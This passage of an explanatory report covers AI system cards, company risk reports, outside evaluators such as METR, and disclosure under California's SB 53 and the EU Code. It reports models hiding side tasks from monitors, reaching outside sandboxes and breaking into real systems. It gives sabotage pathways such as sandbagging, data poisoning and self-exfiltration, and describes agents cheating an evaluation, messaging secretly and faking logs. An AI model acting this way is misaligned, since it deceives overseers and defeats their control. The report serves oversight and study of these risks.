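The wider margin involves the same trade-off as moving the smile detector's threshold. The classifiers will catch more attackers but also block more programmers who are checking their own software for weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and is trying to reduce the classifiers' false positive rate.

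### Harmful conversations

The next part of the card covers how the model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic tests both single messages and longer conversations, in which a user may start with innocent questions and work toward a harmful one.

In single messages, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal drugs. It rarely refused harmless requests. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) and on tracking and surveillance. Results on child safety and mental health were about the same.

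The surveillance result could matter a lot to someone with a violent former partner. The card's executive summary gives the direction of the change but not its size, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether failures rose from 1 in 100 conversations to 2 or to 20. The summary also doesn't mention a fix for either regression.

Anthropic's account of conversations about eating disorders is much more useful. When a single message asked for something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as a way to conceal how little someone was eating, Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly 95.64% of the time through the API, the interface that other companies build on. The rate for Opus 5 was 96.89%. The failure rate therefore rose from 3.11% to 4.36%, an increase of about two-fifths. In Anthropic's own app, the difference was within the margin of error.

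Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to judge users who shared pictures of their bodies. In one case, it commented on whether a user's waist was slim enough for modelling. The standing instructions in Anthropic's own app reduced this behaviour, but developers using the API don't get those instructions and would have to write similar ones.

### Misuse of a model that can act

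An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or filling in forms on a website. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic's products include. Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security work more often than the other models compared, but it also refused malicious requests less often.

The figures appear in a later Transparency Hub entry, for the small model Haiku 5.5. In the coding test, Anthropic gave each model 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, and ran each one ten times. In the other test, Anthropic asked the model to carry out 112 harmful tasks on a computer, including collecting people's data without permission.

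| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Opus 5.5 failed to refuse about 116 of the 610 coding attempts, substantially more than Mythos 5.1, which failed to refuse about 70. The older Haiku 4.5 refused even less often than Opus 5.5.

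How serious this is depends on whether the model's help was any good and how many of the requests would get past the classifiers in the finished product. A refusal rate doesn't measure either. A model can comply with a request for malware, for example, and produce code that doesn't work. A second test with the classifiers switched on would directly measure how many requests get through, and would be more useful to a company deciding whether to adopt the model.

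Anthropic also tested how well the model could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. It used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to see what the model could do if it didn't refuse. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, whose result Anthropic had found inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. The public can't use the variant, but its result makes it more worrying that the released model became less reliable at refusing requests in conversations about influence operations.

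Attackers can also target agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email with invisible text telling it to forward the user's private messages. On a benchmark made by the security company Gray Swan with British and American government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5, compared with 83.2% against Haiku 4.5, which was released about a year earlier. However, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

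### Misbehaviour nobody asked for

The parts of the card covered so far deal with people misusing or attacking the model. The alignment part deals with harmful things the model might do on its own, such as lying about its work or getting around a restriction.

Anthropic's main test is an automated audit, which covers roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic says it broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, and that the testing still has limits.

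Agents usually work in sandboxes, which are walled-off computer environments. In a separate test, a Claude model invented situations that might lead Opus 5.5 to reach outside its sandbox without permission. Opus 5.5 tried to do so in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity because Opus 5.5 only read information, stopped when it met a stronger barrier and reported what it had done.

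Anthropic had good reason to test this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The incidents made Anthropic less certain about its models, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The Opus 5.5 card keeps that estimate and refers to the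 August risk report for the argument.

Some of the evidence comes from tests in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task during an ordinary job without an automated monitor detecting it. For example, a model might plant a hidden way into a system while fixing a bug. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning, which is the step-by-step text the model writes before acting. On one test where the monitor could not read the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5.

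Anthropic's monitors can read the model's reasoning in practice, so the first result applies for now. But this means the model's safety depends heavily on its written reasoning revealing what it is doing.

A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could hide a side task from such a monitor. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

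### How to report a dangerous-capability test

To judge a result such as the 55.8% on engineering problems, a reader needs to know how the developer got it. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting this information. They wrote the first version for chemical and biological tests, but its six headings also suit tests of other dangerous abilities. The table applies these headings to Anthropic's summary of the engineering test on the Transparency Hub.

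| STREAM heading | What the developer should report | What Anthropic's summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability tested, the danger it relates to, and the score that would cause concern | Ability to replace research staff; concern at about 85% |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there are, where they come from and how graders mark the answers | Real engineering problems that staff had solved; no number of problems or grading method |
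| Elicitation | Which version the testers used, with what safeguards, and how hard they tried to get its best performance | The underlying model, without product safeguards; nothing about tools, time or number of attempts |
| Model performance | The score, its uncertainty and the number of runs | 55.8%, with no margin of error |
| Baseline | How well people do on the same test | No measured human score; the 85% is Anthropic's estimate |
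| Interpretation | How the result led to the decision, and what could have changed it | The score is well below 85%, Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling of progress, and METR's findings were consistent |

The summary does well on the first heading because it states in advance the number at which the company would start to worry. Two of the gaps affect what that number means, though Anthropic directs readers to the full card for more detail.

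The first is elicitation. A model often does much better with more time, better tools or several attempts. If the testers gave Opus 5.5 one quick try at each problem, 55.8% could be well below what it can do. The gap between that score and 85% is more reassuring if they gave it all of these advantages.

The second is the baseline. Anthropic's staff had solved all of these problems, but probably not individually or in the time the model had. Testing a few engineers on problems new to them would show whether 85% is a sensible bar. If a typical engineer scored 60%, Opus 5.5 would already be close to that level.

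STREAM lets readers check more, but a developer could follow it perfectly and still choose a poor test. It also doesn't settle how much detail is safe to publish. Sample questions help readers understand a test, for example, but those from a weapons test might also help someone trying to build a weapon.

### Comparing the card with OpenAI's and Google's

Anthropic's cards are unusually long. In late 2025, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, contrasted Claude Opus 4.5's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which described some tests without giving the results (*Claude Opus 4.5*). He complained that Anthropic also withheld some results. A few months later, he called OpenAI's card for GPT 5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's (*GPT 5.5*).

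OpenAI's cards have since grown. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns model and system cards into trading cards, lists the September 2026 documentation for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), an article about the project, reports roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at an ordinary speed. Anthropic's were the longest on average.

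Campsie and colleagues ran into other obstacles besides length. Some cards mostly report scores on coding and mathematics, while others give far more space to safety. Companies often run different tests, and even when two cards report the same test, one company may have let its model use more tools or reason for longer. Many familiar tests have also become too easy, so the best models all score near the top and small differences mean little.

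Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it, so two models with equally good safety scores may not be equally safe in use. A common format for cards would not fix this, but a card can at least report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test.

The most useful improvement for a buyer choosing between Claude and GPT would be a small set of tests that every company runs the same way. The refusal rates above are informative because Anthropic gave all five models the same requests. A similar figure from OpenAI, based on different requests, wouldn't be comparable.

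A long card can also leave out whole subjects. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers added new criteria and companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

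Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. Anthropic's description of Opus 5.5's training data fits this pattern. It lists publicly available information, public and private datasets, user data and text generated by other models, and mentions cleaning and filtering. Mitchell and colleagues asked for at least basic facts about which groups of people the training data covers, and readers can't work those out from this list.

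### The cards that followed

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) came out six days after Opus 5.5, and Haiku 5.5 followed in October. The two later cards mostly help readers interpret the Opus 5.5 card by showing its refusal rates and its 49% success at hidden tasks alongside other models' results. Neither card overturns a finding about Opus 5.5.

They also show how much the cards depend on one another. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 largely because it was no better than Mythos 5.1 in the ways that mattered. It then placed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 below its higher thresholds largely because they were less capable than models that had not reached them, including Opus 5.5. This saves a lot of testing. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological and chemical ability, without human experts or participants. But if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, the mistake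 could affect the cards for all three later models.

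## An outside review of a company's risk report, METR on Anthropic

Anthropic's cards also rely on an argument that none of them contains in full. A system card reports tests on one release. It can show how often Opus 5.5 reached outside its sandbox, but the danger also depends on what Anthropic's staff let the model do, what the company's monitors catch and how people respond to an alarm. These facts about the company apply to several models at once, including some it never releases. Anthropic covers them in a separate risk report, where it argues from tests, safeguards and monitoring to an overall level of risk.

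*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the company's first risk report and a trial run for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Full risk reports followed in February and August 2026. The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

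METR's review of 20 October covers the misalignment part of the August edition. The Opus 5.5 card refers to the same edition, which describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, before Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 was released. The edition covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. METR's verdict therefore applies to Opus 5.5 only if Opus 5.5 is no more dangerous than those two models.

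### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

A misaligned model pursues ends that its developer did not intend. Anthropic is concerned that such a model, if it had wide access inside an organisation, could use that access to tamper with systems or decisions. The report describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could hold back effort on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

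Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it has already observed, unknown misalignment that is pervasive and would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent and would appear only in particular situations, such as when a model works on the code of its own monitor. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do unchecked, and how likely the harm is to get past the safeguards. The risk is the product of these three factors, so one very low factor can keep it low.

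| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if unchecked | Would Anthropic stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low, because the models seem only to be trying too hard to finish their tasks | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Anthropic does not argue that it would be small | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Unlikely, with less confidence than for the pervasive kind | Low, because a model would have to get many steps right | Likely |

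The case also relies on two other claims, both with fairly thin support. The first is that the eight pathways cover the dangers well enough, and the support is mostly that Anthropic thought hard about the possibilities. The second is that nobody has deliberately built a misaligned model, and the support is mostly that such sabotage would be difficult and few people would want to attempt it.

Much of the table depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to undermine oversight on purpose). A long search that finds no misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little to find if the model can't hide it, but much weaker evidence if it can.

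To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that a dangerous misalignment exists is 10%, the chance that it leads to a serious attempt at harm is 10%, and the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards is 10%. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the model is good at hiding. The first figure might rise to 50%, because a clean record would be weak evidence of safety, and the third to 100%. The risk is then 1 in 20, fifty times higher, because one assumption was wrong.

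Anthropic's argument about monitoring also has several steps. A model trying to cause harm would probably have to make many attempts, many of these would be monitored, at least one would be flagged, and staff would then step in. A monitor that catches 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten, provided that each is caught or missed independently of the others. If it catches only 5% of attempts, the chance falls to 40%. If all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot, the monitor may catch none of them. A reader therefore needs to know which kinds of attempts the monitors miss, as well as how often they catch one.

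The evidence on known misalignment was also incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported an incident during its own testing of Mythos 5, one of the two models covered, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. On 9 September, Anthropic said it still planned to review them.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They checked a case that Anthropic had built, which is a smaller job than gathering evidence and building their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

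METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt affects how much a reader can learn from a finding of "low". Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A finding of "low" reduces that estimate to only about 9% if the methods would miss a high risk nine times in ten, but to about 1% if they would miss it one time in ten.

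METR agreed because the model's capabilities were limited, which also makes the conclusion less durable. That argument gets weaker with each improvement in capability, whereas good safeguards might continue to work on a somewhat more capable model. Opus 5.5 was already at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the conclusion depends on limited capability.

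METR had also criticised the earlier February edition. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI-driven research was very low.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the August report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission matters to public readers because the report's argument relies on monitoring both to stop harm and to justify the belief that little misalignment exists.

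A careful reader of the public material could still have concluded that the safeguards had gaps and that the argument depended heavily on Claim 1. Anthropic's published list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and an appendix describes the monitoring and its limits. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers several lapses that Anthropic had disclosed, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But a public reader could only guess whether the missing examples would make the monitoring look better or worse.

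The report's section on AI research had a similar problem, and here we can compare the two versions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

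The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, but it would fit a value of 1.3 just as well. The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

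Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a general defence of withholding evidence, arguing that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outside evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible reason not to print a list of what the monitors miss, but a much weaker reason not to tell readers that the omitted examples make the monitoring look worse, since one sentence saying so would have helped an attacker very little.

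### METR inside Anthropic

The same 15 October announcement gave six METR staff employee-like access to Anthropic. The reviewers of the misalignment section had agreed to their work earlier and did not have that access. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models or practices, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

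METR published its first large report from this arrangement, on the speed of AI research, on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

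METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share is right and the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. With this much uncertainty, nobody outside the company can tell from the headline figure whether the pace had more or less than doubled.

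METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, which they could not tell from the August risk report.

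Giving evaluators access also helps a company find problems itself. Preparing transcripts for METR led Anthropic to the fourth break-in before the evaluators had to find anything.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme, with four organisations, on 16 November. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had made the case for such work in September. Outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before release. That summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Outside testers could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

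The terms differ between the four organizations. Apollo Research describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gives its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

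| Assessor | What it examines | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control; six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks from early December | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee gets the full version |
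| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward; a test of its monitors is also planned | OpenAI's general terms for assessors |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

The general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

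The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. If Transluce's most worrying result were about an internal model, the board committee would learn of it without the public being told.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to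 more staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI therefore seems not to have kept the promise so far, although it and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### How much assurance this provides

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

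- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

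METR's October review fits the lower end, because its only source was a document Anthropic had written. The outside evaluations in system cards can also rest largely on the company's own reporting. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic had the same right to edit the summary as it had for Opus 5.5.

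METR's November work used interviews and internal data, so it looks more like AAL-2, at least on the one subject it covered. The OpenAI pilots examine some areas in depth but are too narrow to assess the company as a whole. None of these arrangements could rule out deception, because the companies still decide what outsiders may see.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's criticisms of two risk reports are decent evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but they don't answer the point about authority. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government examiners, Anthropic can end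 METR's access.

Brundage and colleagues would address some of this with mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the many people who wrote the paper, so some of the people recommending more audits work for organisations that would carry them out. The paper's proposals for policing auditors are more persuasive because they would constrain these contributors' own employers.

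They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. METR's October review would be a good candidate, because it covered the models Anthropic had in July. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

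## Disclosure required by law, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed to the review. Companies that publish cards voluntarily also decide when to publish them and for which models, as two of the largest did in spring 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental but opened the model to free users of its Gemini app within days. Google published the card about three weeks after the launch.

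OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. At first it offered the model only through its API, so the first customers were downstream developers. A toymaker deciding whether to move its bear from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have had no card to read for the new model.

Google's excuse depended on the word "experimental" and OpenAI's on the word "frontier", and each company chose what its word meant.

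### Who has to publish under SB 53

California has since adopted its own legal definition of "frontier". The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the act, the legislature finds that not all developers' voluntary reports are consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

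SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers. A company with 10,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the threshold after about 116 days of continuous running. Stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

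A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the developer's website and contact information. Mitchell and colleagues asked for much of this in the first two parts of their 2019 model card.

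A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

The law doesn't require outside evaluation. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply with the third item by disclosing that.

The safety framework is a separate public document in which a large developer explains how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must follow the framework. It can weaken a commitment, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

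A system card or model card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The big laboratories' cards contain far more than the law requires, so any of them could cut most of its card and still comply.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere don't count.

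SB 53 would have made Google's delay hard to defend if Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law exempts models given to outsiders mainly to help develop or evaluate them, but free users of an app can use the model for anything they like. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for GPT-4.1. If the model was above the threshold, OpenAI would have owed a report whatever it called the model. Otherwise, it could still have released GPT-4.1 without a card.

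### Redactions, incidents and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer doesn't have to say whether the missing material makes it look better or worse, a problem that also arose with the examples Anthropic withheld from its August risk report.

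Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
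- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides the confidential channel for both kinds of report, and the public can't obtain either kind through a records request. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

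Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a missing or deficient report, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

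These definitions mattered in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model, so the public had no right to one about these models before the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents took part, and agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

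At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. Three of the four definitions require death, injury or a realised catastrophe, none of which occurred. The fourth, which covers deception, comes much closer to applying. Faked logs look like an attempt to defeat monitoring, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it did. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks it "far from clear" whether existing state laws required a report.

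The public learned of the attack because OpenAI itself disclosed it. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

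The best-known accusation under SB 53 so far concerns a released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's framework promises special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not keep its commitments when it launched the model. Breaking such a promise would mainly have been embarrassing before SB 53, but it can now lead to a fine if the attorney general agrees with the allegation and takes the company to court.

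In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

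The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the state's main response to the first big test of SB 53, its AI safety law. The complaint's heading doesn't cite SB 53. It cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than the technology. SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of another law can count as unfair competition in California.

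### Two documents under the EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires more paperwork than SB 53, but most of it goes to regulators and business customers. The Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats training with more than 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and so needs stricter treatment. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in about 12 days.

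The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements, but must show that it does in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Two documents in the Code resemble parts of a card. One is the Model Documentation Form, from the transparency chapter. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this chapter is relevant to all makers of general-purpose models. The form covers basic facts such as the model's size, release date, licence, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. The European Commission (2025) asks signatories to keep the documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that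 plan to build on the model.

The Form indicates who may see each entry. Downstream developers receive the parts they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Regulators can see more, including details of training and energy use, but only on request. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require them to.

This could be more useful than a public card for a company like FoloToy, because the company could ask OpenAI for further information and expect an answer. The Form should show a toymaker what OpenAI intended the model for. But it has no section for a running list of known failures, so a toymaker might not learn from it that the model had talked to a child about matches.

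The Safety and Security Model Report is much closer to the risk chapters of a frontier system card. Only makers of models with systemic risk need one. The company describes how it wants the model to behave, which risks it identified, how it tested for them and what safeguards it added. It must also justify its decision to release the model. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that a regulator can judge the results independently. Random selection prevents the company from choosing its five most flattering examples.

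Signatories give the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law firm BCLP notes that they must do so before they put the model on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days in some cases, if the company supplies an interim report. It also calls for an unredacted report, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

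The EU AI Act requires companies to publish one document, a summary of the content they used to train their models. SB 53 does not require them to disclose anything about training data, which is one of the subjects they disclose least about.

Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties that the Form covers. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. An exempt developer must still publish the training summary, and models that pose systemic risk don't qualify. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but few open-weight developers are likely to reach its higher threshold.

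### What the Commission can enforce now

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

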